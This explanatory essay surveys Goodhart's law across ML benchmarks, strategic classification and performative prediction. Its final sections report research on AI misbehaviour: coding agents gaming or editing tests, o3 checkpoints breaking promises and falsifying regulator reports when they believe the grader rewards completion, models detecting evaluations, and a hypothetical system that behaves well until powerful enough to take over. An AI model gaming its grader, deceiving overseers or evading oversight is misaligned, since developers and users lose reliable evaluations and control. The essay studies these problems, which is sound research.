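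The drop therefore doesn't measure cheating alone. One of the paper's examples is a 51-fold speedup on multiplication by a diagonal matrix, a task that was also among Sakana's headline results in February. The kernel does the right calculation, but the PyTorch version does much unnecessary arithmetic. In another example, a 124-fold speedup, the correct answer is the same for every input, so the kernel can output it without doing the calculation. The most impressive speedups came from tasks that were poor measures of kernel quality, which is regressional Goodhart.

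### Sorting coding agents' failures by variant

Coding agents are language models that write code, run commands and read the results over many steps. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, connect their failures to the four variants of Goodhart's law. The paper is mainly about a small, inexpensive detector, which they trained on recordings of agents attempting command-line tasks. The recordings come with 11 categories of exploit, and Belenky and his co-authors assign four of them to variants. But their definitions differ from the ones in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, which they cite:

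| Variant | Manheim and Garrabrant | Belenky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise | The correlation weakens under optimisation |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds | Beyond some threshold, further optimisation makes the goal worse |
| Causal | The regulator's own action causes the collapse | Proxy and goal share a cause, and optimising the proxy doesn't affect that cause |
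| Adversarial | An agent with different goals causes the collapse | An optimiser actively exploits the gap between proxy and goal |

Only the two causal definitions are similar, and the newer one covers just part of the original category. The new regressional definition is roughly Goodhart's law itself. The new extremal definition describes overoptimisation, which can have several causes. The new adversarial definition no longer requires a second agent with its own goals, so it could cover Sims's falling creatures.

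These differences affect how Belenky and colleagues classify failures. They call "hollow implementations", which pass the check without doing the work, extremal. But their example of a causal failure is almost the same behaviour, a language model that writes passing tests without the development effort that normally makes tests a sign of correct code. They also classify faked outputs as extremal, but faking an output bypasses the work that should have produced it, so it is at least partly causal under the original definitions. They call it adversarial when an agent reads the checking program to find the expected answers. The effect on the score resembles that of a teacher dictating answers to pupils, which is causal. Reading the program would also be adversarial if the agent had goals of its own.

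The agents in these recordings did have a different goal, because the prompt told them to look for exploits. That applies to all 11 categories, so it can't be a reason to call only one of them adversarial. The prompt also means the recordings can't show which exploits agents would choose without being asked. The paper leaves labelling individual recordings by variant to future work.

### What agents do on real benchmarks

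Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing attempts on five existing benchmarks. They call a pass "unearned" if the agent didn't really solve the task, and a "violation" only if there is also evidence that it knowingly exploited the evaluation to get credit. An incomplete program that happens to pass is unearned but isn't a violation.

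On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. In many of the violations, the agent found the reference solution in the project's stored history. An agent can do this without knowing anything about how the tests work, as long as it knows that such histories often contain solutions.

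The rates may have fallen partly because the models passed different tasks, since a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it instead. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67%. The models also ran under different conditions, and language-model judges decided whether each agent had acted knowingly. The figures suggest that more capable models don't always exploit tests more, but they don't show why the rates fell.

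Ordinary mistakes can also make test scores diverge from real quality, even when no agent exploits the tests. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then runs further tests that the agents haven't seen. High visible scores often overstated how well a program met its specification, especially on longer tasks. Some agents deliberately exploited the visible tests, but more often the features of a program failed to work together. If the visible tests mostly check features one at a time, choosing programs by their scores will cause regressional failure by favouring some programs whose features don't work together.

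### Does this count as adversarial?

Random mutation has no goals, so under the original definitions the evolved exploits are extremal or causal, not adversarial. Ofria's organisms are the hardest to classify, because selection favoured the fast replication he was trying to prevent. They could be called adversaries if whatever selection favours counts as a goal, but so could bacteria that evolve drug resistance, and the term would no longer separate agents that plan around an evaluator from things that merely survive it.

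The case for calling all of these failures adversarial is that, in each, designers who fix one flaw often discover another. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana used, warns that new exploits emerge after developers patch the known ones and are often harder to detect. When Luo and colleagues blocked one recorded exploit, the same protected information was still reachable by another route. They therefore ran fresh attempts after each repair, and none reached the information with the final patches in place.

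This is a good reason to test an evaluator as carefully as one would against an attacker, but it doesn't show that the search behaves like one. In *The Goodhart Game*, John_Maxwell (2019) argues that an adversary looks for an input that a system handles badly, whereas an optimiser looks for one that maximises something. The system may also handle the optimiser's choice badly, but Maxwell doubts that adversaries and optimisers have much else in common.

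Suppose a search can reach ten exploits that score 100 and one correct program that scores 90. An optimiser will choose an exploit, and so will an adversary who wants the project to fail. If the designer improves the test so that the correct program scores 101, the optimiser will choose that program, even though all ten exploits still work. The adversary will still submit an exploit. The designer therefore has to remove every exploit to stop the adversary, but only has to make the correct program score higher than the exploits to stop the optimiser. Designers seldom know which exploits a stronger search would reach, so ensuring that the correct program scores highest can be nearly as hard as removing every exploit.

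Maxwell also argues that complete protection from adversaries would require a system that never makes mistakes. If one classifier is right 99% of the time and another, with unrelated errors, is right 99.9% of the time, the first is wrong in about 10 out of 11 disagreements. An attacker can therefore find the first classifier's mistakes by looking for disagreements. A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that this counts too much as an attack. If a cat detector mistakes close-ups of the sun for cats, those pictures aren't adversarial examples, because they are far from any image an attacker would be likely to start with. Maxwell replied that he counts any input someone chooses to fool the classifier. By that definition, the result of a blind search doesn't qualify, because nobody chose it to fool anything.

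Whether a system understands its evaluator also affects which defences work. Evolutionary search uses only the test's scores, so keeping the test's code secret doesn't stop it, but limiting the number of attempts helps. In the earlier example, blind mutation needed about 100,000 candidates to find the exploit, so a limit of 1,000 would have prevented it 99% of the time. A coding agent that can read the test might need only one attempt, so designers also have to hide the test and its answers from such agents.

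## Classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour

People can exploit a test that they can read, just as a coding agent can. Lenders, employers and schools often score people with a weighted sum of a few facts about them. The people being scored can learn the weights and change those facts, even though the rule itself doesn't search for anything or model anyone.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that chooses pupils by how many books their parents own, because children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. Parents who know how the school chooses can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

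### A game with a published rule

Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change his features, at a cost that both players know. He wants to be accepted but also to keep that cost low. Jury wants each decision to be the correct one for the person's original features. Because she moves first, she can choose a rule with Contestant's response in mind.

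Suppose that people who score 5 or more are qualified and that passing is worth 1. Each point people add to their score reduces their net gain by 0.5 and doesn't make them more qualified. They would lose overall by adding more than 2 points, so nobody does. With a pass mark of 5, everyone who starts at 3 or above passes, assuming that people who would just break even also raise their scores.

A pass mark of 7 restores the original sorting, because only people who start at 5 or above will pay to reach it. But qualified people who start between 5 and 7 now have to pay for a result they deserved. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the total spending is the same under either pass mark, but it comes from unqualified people when the mark is 5 and from qualified people when it is 7. Jury's payoff counts only correct decisions, so the higher mark is a perfect solution in this game.

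*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) names audit risk as the missing lever. Suppose the school in the example keeps the mark at 5, audits half of the people who pass and fails anyone with an inflated score. Inflating a score is then worth only 0.5 on average, so people below 4 stop trying. A fine of 1 for those it catches removes the gain, and honest people lose nothing. However, the school needs a way to discover the original scores of the people it audits.

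The pass-mark example is easy to solve because only one number matters. Hardt and colleagues extend the solution to "separable" costs, where moving from x to y costs c₂(y) − c₁(x), or nothing if that is negative. Under any published rule, people pass if moving to the accepted state with the lowest c₂ costs them no more than passing is worth. For a given rule, this depends only on their c₁, so every rule accepts the people whose c₁ is above some cut-off, and Jury only has to find the best cut-off.

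For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always do it unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption about local search problems, efficient methods can't always find even a local optimum. Both results concern worst cases. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when they assumed only a little gaming and got the costs partly wrong.

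### When some people can manipulate more easily

Raising the pass mark restores the sorting only because everyone faces the same cost. Suppose instead that the cost per point is 0.25 for half the population and 1 for the other half. People in the first group can then raise their scores by up to 4 points, and those in the second by only 1. With a pass mark of 5, 25% of decisions are wrong. Any mark from 6 to 9 reduces this to 15%, the lowest rate any pass mark can achieve. At 6, all the mistakes are unqualified people from the first group who pass, while at 9 they are all qualified people from the second group who fail.

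The score now partly measures how easily someone can raise it, which adds to its error. This failure is adversarial because the subjects cause it, but its mechanism is regressional Goodhart. Differences in the cost of raising a score can also make the classifier more accurate. If each extra unit of score costs qualified people 0.25 and unqualified people 1, a pass mark between 6 and 9 classifies everyone correctly.

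### Campbell's law as two rounds of selection

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law, an agent can exploit a metric without altering anyone's score. The model has two equations:

- the regulator's metric: M_R = G_R + X
- the agent's metric: M_A = G_A × X

G_R is the regulator's goal, G_A is the agent's goal, and X is the error in the regulator's metric. The agent knows which metric the regulator will use and selects first.

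Suppose an employer hires the people with the highest test scores, and a recruitment agency decides who takes the test. The agency wants its friends to get the jobs, so G_A is 1 for a friend and −1 for a stranger. It selects for G_A × X by sending friends who score above their ability and strangers who score below theirs. If half of all applicants are friends, half of the people the agency sends will be too, which makes it look impartial, but most of the highest scorers will be friends.

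The employer also gets worse workers. Suppose ability and error have independent, bell-shaped distributions with equal variance, so that each extra point of score predicts half a point of ability. If the agency sends the top tenth of applicants by its own metric, all of them have large errors, positive or negative. Among them, an extra point of score predicts only about 0.24 points of ability on average.

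### Correcting a rule in advance

Hennessy and Goodhart study a statistician whose training data are unmanipulated but whose future subjects will manipulate their inputs at a known cost. Suppose a prediction rises by β for each unit of some input, and raising the input by a units costs the subject ½ca². The subject gains βa, so the best choice is a = β/c, which inflates the prediction by β²/c. If a rule has several inputs with the same cost, the total inflation is proportional to the sum of their squared β values.

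Ridge regression, a standard method for fitting noisy data, penalises the sum of the squared slopes, so it also limits manipulation. Statisticians normally use it for a different reason. Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the slopes, does the same when the difficulty of manipulation rises extremely steeply with the size of the change.

Hennessy and Goodhart's method judges each candidate rule by how it would perform after people had responded to it. When costs depend on the absolute change in an input, the method lowers the rule's intercept because everyone's prediction has gone up by the same amount. This is like raising a pass mark from 5 to 7. When costs depend on the percentage change, the method reduces the slopes instead. If everyone exaggerated an input by 10%, dividing its slope by 1.1 would cancel the exaggeration.

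### A field experiment in Kenya

These corrections require knowing what manipulation costs. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured this in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi that ran in 2019 and 2020. At the time, about 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan from an app that judged borrowers by how they used their phones. One fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then taken $30,000 in a day.

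Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to predictions of their income, intelligence and other traits. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. The experiment had three kinds of week:

1. In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment, so the app recorded their normal behaviour.
2. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The responses revealed how costly each behaviour was to change.
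3. In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whose phone use looked like that of, say, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned either a standard rule or one that allowed for manipulation, and either hid the rule or showed it.

Participants who saw the rule received it as a sentence. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example that starts at 200 shillings, subtracts 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 evening texts, and adds 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants could use sliders to calculate how much they would earn by behaving differently.

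Texts were easy to manipulate and calls were harder. The standard income rule subtracted 0.395 cents per text sent and added 0.625 cents per call made. Dividing these weights by the estimated costs of manipulation (a = β/c) gives a best response of about 11 fewer texts a week but only 1.3 more calls. The adjusted rule cut the weight on texts to 0.107 cents but the weight on calls only to 0.542 cents.

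The typical errors in the weekly payments, pooled across all the predicted traits, were:

| | Rule hidden | Rule shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule adjusted for manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The adjusted rule, when shown, had an error 9.3% above that of the hidden standard rule. The difference in error between the two rules when shown was statistically significant for all traits together (p = 0.021) but not for income alone (p = 0.495).

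Participants who didn't see the rule often guessed wrongly what the app would reward. 39% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the profitable direction, compared with 75% among those who saw the rule.

The standard rule in both columns used at most three inputs and no model of the participants, but its error rose when the participants learned how it worked. Adversarial failure can therefore affect even a very weak learner, as long as its subjects know the rule, gain from a better result and are able to respond. Here people outside the system learn what gets a high score, whereas a trained system that targets its grader has to learn this itself.

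The exact percentages may not apply to real lending. The predictions were poor to begin with, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Participants also had just a week to exploit each rule, whereas borrowers could practise for months and share what they learn. The cost model correctly predicted that the standard rule would have the larger error, but it overestimated that error ($7.78 against an actual $4.64). Its prediction for the adjusted rule was close ($4.02 against $4.13).

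### Gaming or improvement?

Making more phone calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so the Kenyan participants were clearly gaming the rule. Other cases are less clear. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Once applicants know this, they contribute more. The company gets better applicants if contributing teaches people to program, but if good programmers merely tend to contribute, it gets the same applicants with more contributions.

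Miller and colleagues count a rule as encouraging improvement if people's responses to it raise the average level of the quality the designer cares about, and as encouraging gaming otherwise.

The right pass mark can depend on whether people raise their scores by studying or by cheating. Suppose that raising a score by studying makes people more qualified, at the same 0.5 a unit. With a pass mark of 5, everyone who starts between 3 and 5 studies until they reach it, and all of them deserve to pass. If starting scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, 70% of people end up qualified. If the school raises the mark to 7, the people between 3 and 5 don't study, and only 50% end up qualified. The school would see the same cluster of scores at 5 whether people had studied or cheated, but it should raise the mark only if they had cheated.

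Miller and colleagues prove that this problem is as hard as telling cause from effect. Suppose two traits, A and B, are correlated, people can change only A, and a designer wants a rule that leads them to raise B. Such a rule exists if A causes B (assuming that some change in A raises B on average), but not if B causes A. So anyone who could always solve the designer's problem could also tell which of any two correlated traits causes the other.

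Correlations alone generally don't reveal that direction, so a designer with only past records can't be sure which incentives will work. Experiments can reveal it, and Miller and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't make good incentives impossible.

Using only inputs that cause the goal isn't enough, and isn't always necessary. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but rewarding marks still leads to learning if studying is easier than cheating. The designer has to know what people can change, how hard each change is and what it affects.

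Most work on strategic classification assumes that changing a person's features never changes their true quality. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops this assumption and proposes a learning method that allows for both gaming and real change. Björkegren and colleagues' correction does make this assumption, so it could wrongly reduce the weight on an input that people can improve honestly.

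### When retraining settles down

Institutions often respond to gaming by keeping a rule secret and periodically refitting it on new data. Refitting can undo a good rule. In the pass-mark example with gaming, a mark of 7 sorts people correctly. Everyone who started between 5 and 7 now scores 7, so the new data contain no scores in that range, and any pass mark within it fits the data perfectly. If the school refits the rule and chooses 6, unqualified people who start between 4 and 5 can pass again.

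In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, a more general theory of predictions that change the data they are about. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains that a prediction rule is performatively stable if its predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them. Refitting such a rule leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a traffic service forecasts a delay of f minutes, some drivers stay at home because of the forecast, and the actual delay is 60 − 0.5f. Each day, the service uses the previous day's delay as its new forecast. Starting from 60, the forecasts are 30, 45, 37.5 and so on, and they settle at 40, where forecast and delay agree. If drivers respond more strongly, so that the delay is 60 − 1.5f, a forecast of 24 would match the actual delay. But if the service starts at 30, its next forecasts are 15, 37.5 and 3.75,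 each further from 24 than the last.

The forecasts settle if a one-minute change in the forecast changes the delay by less than a minute. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this condition for training losses that are smooth and curve upwards everywhere. Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ is the loss's minimum curvature and β limits how fast its slope can change. In the traffic example with squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition holds when ε is 0.5 but not when it is 1.5.

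Repeatedly refitting a classifier can fail if its subjects respond too strongly to each new version, which can easily happen. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with three inputs, the most predictive of which was easy to manipulate. With each refit, the weight on that input jumped between about 3 and about 0. The rule's squared error was always below 2 on its training data and always above 1,000 once people responded. A rule designed to allow for manipulation had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded.

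Refitting on data from all earlier rounds can stop the jumping. In a similar simulation in an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), this method needed more than a thousand published rules to get close to the best one. Most of the improvement came early, though, and the error fell from nearly 4,000 to 4.4 after three refits. Repeated refitting might be acceptable for a spam filter, but not for a lender that has to wait a year to see who repays.

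*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that institutions should stay continually involved with the effects of their predictions instead of looking for an equilibrium. The simulations partly support this, since they show that waiting for retraining to converge can be a bad plan. But institutions still need a rule in the meantime, and the Kenyan experiment shows that anticipating people's responses can help institutions choose a better one.

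A stable rule can still be a bad one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can pass very demanding calibration tests and still have the largest possible prediction error. Suppose a lender forecasts a 10% default rate and charges low interest, and 10% of its borrowers default. If it forecasts 50% instead, it charges so much that 50% default. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the average squared error is 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second, and five times as many people default. This failure is causal and doesn't require any borrower to game the forecast. A lender that only checks whether its forecasts come true would have no reason to prefer the 10% forecast.

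## Language models that learn what their grader wants

In the Kenyan experiment, the rule stayed fixed while the people it scored learned how to earn more from it. Reinforcement learning also gives a language model many chances to discover what earns a high score. If the model learns to represent its grader, and favours what the grader rewards over what users or developers want, then the model that the designer trained to raise the proxy becomes the second agent that adversarial Goodhart requires. In 2022, Gao and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model, but current models are much more capable.

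### What makes a trained system an adversary

A trained system needs three things before it can work against its designer in this way:

- **Information about the grader.** The system has to represent what the grader rewards. It might find this in a file, work it out from the task or pick it up during training.
- **The ability to act on that information.** It needs some way of changing its output that the grader will score more highly.
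- **A tendency to side with the grader.** When the grader rewards one thing and users or developers want another, the system does what the grader rewards.

The evolved programs that exploited faulty tests could raise their scores without any information about what was scoring them. A model that knows a great deal about its grader can still do what the user asked.

It's easy to confuse the tendency to side with a grader with the bad behaviour it sometimes causes. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the two. Reward-hacking means taking actions that the designers didn't intend but that lead to high reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would lead to high reward and acting on the answer. Meinke, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an example of every combination:

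| | No reasoning about reward | Reasoning about reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended behaviour** | A model simply solves a coding task | A model could fake its way past the tests, but expects a grader to catch it and doesn't |
| **Unintended behaviour** | A boat in a racing game spins in circles to collect points | A model fakes its way past the tests because it expects a higher reward |

The model in the top right is the hardest to detect, because its behaviour is exactly what the designers wanted.

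Garrabrant's AI example of adversarial Goodhart is a system that behaves well only while it lacks power. The goal is a system that does what people want forever, and the proxy is whether it does so during training, when it couldn't take over even if it tried. If the system has some other goal and understands that developers will deploy whatever scores well, behaving well serves that other goal until the system is powerful enough to stop cooperating. This failure is also extremal, because the developers never tested the system when it had power, but the system's own choices make the proxy diverge from the goal once it has power.

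A system can favour its grader without any such plan. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes instrumental reward-seekers, which seek the grader's approval as a means to another goal, from terminal ones, for which approval is the goal. Garrabrant's system is instrumental, and it matches what he and Manheim called a misaligned agent. A terminal reward-seeker is closer to their cobra effect, because the designer's own scoring created its goal. Once graders lose their influence, an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to keep pleasing them, while a terminal one has lost what guided its behaviour.

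### Aiming at the grader or at the goal

Does strong optimisation against an imperfect grader always produce a system that exploits the grader's mistakes? The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that it doesn't. His argument, using the example of a system meant to make diamonds, goes roughly as follows:

1. One possible design contains a planner that looks for whichever plan a grader will rate most highly. Suppose that the grader truly cares about diamonds.
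2. The grader can't be right about every plan. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so at least one bad plan will almost certainly get an enormous rating.
3. The planner aims at high ratings, so a plan that fools the grader counts as a success. It therefore has a reason to search for the grader's errors.
4. A system that has come to value diamonds through training has no such reason. Fooling its own judgement wouldn't produce any diamonds.

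On this view, the failure belongs to a particular design, in which a system aims at an evaluation, and not to optimisation as such.

Turner also thought that acquired values could be imperfect without causing a disaster. He treated values as influences on decisions that become active in particular situations, not as a quantity that the system maximises. If the diamond-maker lost a habit of modifying plans whenever a small change would yield more diamonds, it would stop making those changes, but it wouldn't start building a world without diamonds. A value that controlled all of someone's decisions, but only when they saw a certain QR code, probably wouldn't change how their life turned out.

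Rohin Shah replied that a capable system's plans must be strongly selected for something, whatever its design. A system that values diamonds still has to evaluate its options. If it finds a more efficient manufacturing process that introduces some impurities, it has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond, and even a tiny gain in efficiency matters a lot across a huge number of factories. Its search for efficiency is also, in effect, a search for errors in its own concept of a diamond. Shah asked how this differed from searching for errors in a grader.

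His other main reply was that the values themselves come from an imperfect training signal. Trainers might reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because they mistook them for real diamonds. Or they might reward thoughts about "pretty, transparent rocks", which lead to diamonds during training but later lead the system to fill the universe with clear quartz. Considering only two or three plans instead of all possible ones doesn't solve this, because whatever generated those plans might have the wrong values too.

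Another commenter thought the two sides were answering different questions. Turner was asking how a system's motivation should work, and Shah was also asking how training could produce that motivation. Training can go wrong under either design, since a learned grader might be the wrong one. But only the design that aims at evaluations also gives the planner a reason to fool its grader. Shah answered that whether two problems are worse than one depends on how big they are. He expected that anyone who could reliably instil the right values would already have the tools to fix most errors in evaluation. He also pointed out that a system aiming at someone's approval doesn't need its values specified in advance.

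Turner seems right about adversarial Goodhart, and Shah about the other variants. A system that makes quartz has learned an imperfect proxy for what its designers wanted, and isn't trying to fool anyone. Strong optimisation leads the system to cases where that proxy fails.

Neither argument shows which design training will produce, but Turner made a prediction about systems that optimise for a grader: "I think we thankfully won't get them."

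### Changing what a model believes about its grader

This prediction is hard to test by watching a model. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how much their behaviour changed in response.

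They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of synthetic documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy learned that OpenAI's automated grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. If R is the share of programs that use list comprehensions, the effect is

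R(grader likes them, users don't) − R(users like them, grader doesn't)

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows its users. The researchers usually converted the shares to log-odds first, to compare features that start out common with ones that start out rare. The documents described what the grader and users preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the models couldn't just imitate an example.

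The experiment depended on the two preferences conflicting. In early tests, Højmark and colleagues taught models the preferences of only one authority at a time. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned that EU law favored list comprehensions, it used them because it inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law. Similarly, a model that aims to help its users might copy the grader's preferences because it assumes that users share them.

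The researchers didn't describe these preferences in the prompt, though that would have been simpler. Many of the claims were implausible, such as one that a company's leadership had mandated a style of loop, so a capable model might recognise the prompt as a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. That may well be right, but it means the method is better at measuring changes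 in a model than at establishing whom the model ultimately serves.

### What changed as o3 trained

Højmark and colleagues then tested four saved versions, or checkpoints, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

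Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences over each other authority's more than earlier checkpoints did. The differences in how much they followed the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to any preferences they read about. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but the evidence was mixed for two other sets of tasks.

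Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping its word and completing the task. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

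| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. A second task, in which the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern.

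The documents didn't teach the late checkpoint to lie, because it broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of them. Its behavior changed much more when it learned the opposite, that the grader rewards honesty. It then mostly kept its promises, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership cares more about finishing the task, so its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewards.

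The models' written reasoning gives a different impression. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Mentioning a grader is an unreliable sign that a model is acting on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, since a model can do either without the other.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 after this training. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing test files, so the coding training seems to have strengthened a broader tendency to please the grader. If so, training on a proxy with exploitable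 errors can help produce a model that tries to exploit them.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a one-person project done during a course, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues warn that they had to revise their documents and training method extensively before the measurements became reliable, so a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents didn't change its beliefs enough. Even so, the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has the effect seen in o3.

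### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Developers don't set out to reward thoughts about graders, so why would such thoughts become more common? Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that changes in a model's traits during reinforcement learning follow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, where offspring inherit their parents' traits exactly, the equation is

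change in a trait's average = Cov(trait, fitness) / average fitness

In training, reward takes the place of fitness. A trait becomes more common if answers that have it tend to score higher, whether or not the trait causes the higher score. Best-of-n also favors whatever correlates with the proxy, but training makes the change permanent and then selects again from the changed model. In experiments with language models, Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the equation closely tracked the actual changes.

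How common a trait is at the start matters as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for a widely used training method that compares several answers to the same prompt. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of answers, and those answers beat the average by Ā (in standardised units), then each batch of training raises the logarithm of the behaviour's weight by

k × π × Ā

where k depends on the training set-up. Suppose k × Ā stays at 0.1. A behaviour that starts in 1% of answers then becomes the majority after about 1,000 batches, but one that starts in 0.1% takes about 10,000. According to the report, combining a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage under the reward predicted its development more accurately than the initial frequency alone.

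A rare strategy such as reasoning about the grader may therefore take a long time to spread, and by then the model may have learned to do each task well without it. But the essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at one kind of task. It can practice a trick that works only on that task up to 10,000 times. If it splits the attempts evenly among 100 kinds of task, it can practice each such trick at most 100 times, but it can still practice a strategy that transfers perfectly between tasks up to 10,000 times. The tricks therefore take longer to catch up, which gives the general strategy more time to become common in the model's behavior.

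In the toy model, reward-seeking can outcompete the model's other habits on a single task either by starting out more effective, provided the others don't improve too quickly, or by improving fast enough to overtake them. Adding more kinds of task strengthens both effects if the skill of reward-seeking transfers well. In the essay's simulations, adding enough kinds of task could make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start. The initial rarity and the variety of tasks needed to offset it followed an approximate power law.

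The toy model assumes that every answer is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker do it. These are strong assumptions, and the essay itself advises against taking the details too seriously. One commenter objected that the toy model ignores how hard it is to learn to seek reward. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on skills specific to each task, a language model might do better to improve those skills directly. Another commenter thought that narrower motives could make the most effective strategies easier to notice and learn.

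The variety of environments alone can't explain why a model would learn to serve its grader instead of its user. Arithmetic is also useful in many environments, as another commenter pointed out, and so is trying to do what the user wants.

Errors in the grader could explain why training favours reward-seeking. Suppose one model seeks reward and another tries to do what the user wants, and both score 0.8 on the 95% of tasks where the grader rewards what the user wants. On the other 5%, the reward-seeker still scores 0.8, but the other model scores only 0.2. The reward-seeker then averages 0.80 and the other model 0.77, so training favours the reward-seeker. With a perfect grader, training would favour reward-seeking only if thinking about the grader helped the model find good answers. Better graders should therefore weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking, even when training is extremely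 varied.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

### Models that recognise a test

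A system that optimizes for its graders' approval also benefits from detecting when a grader is present. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work by Joe Needham and others reporting that large language models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. In Højmark and colleagues' own tests, one model reasoned that graders would reward choosing users, so it chose the users' preferred option over the grader's. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and submitted the code that users would like. Højmark and colleagues picked these transcripts by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

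Such tests are hard to interpret because a model that serves its users out of care for them gets the same result as one that serves them because it expects a grader to approve.

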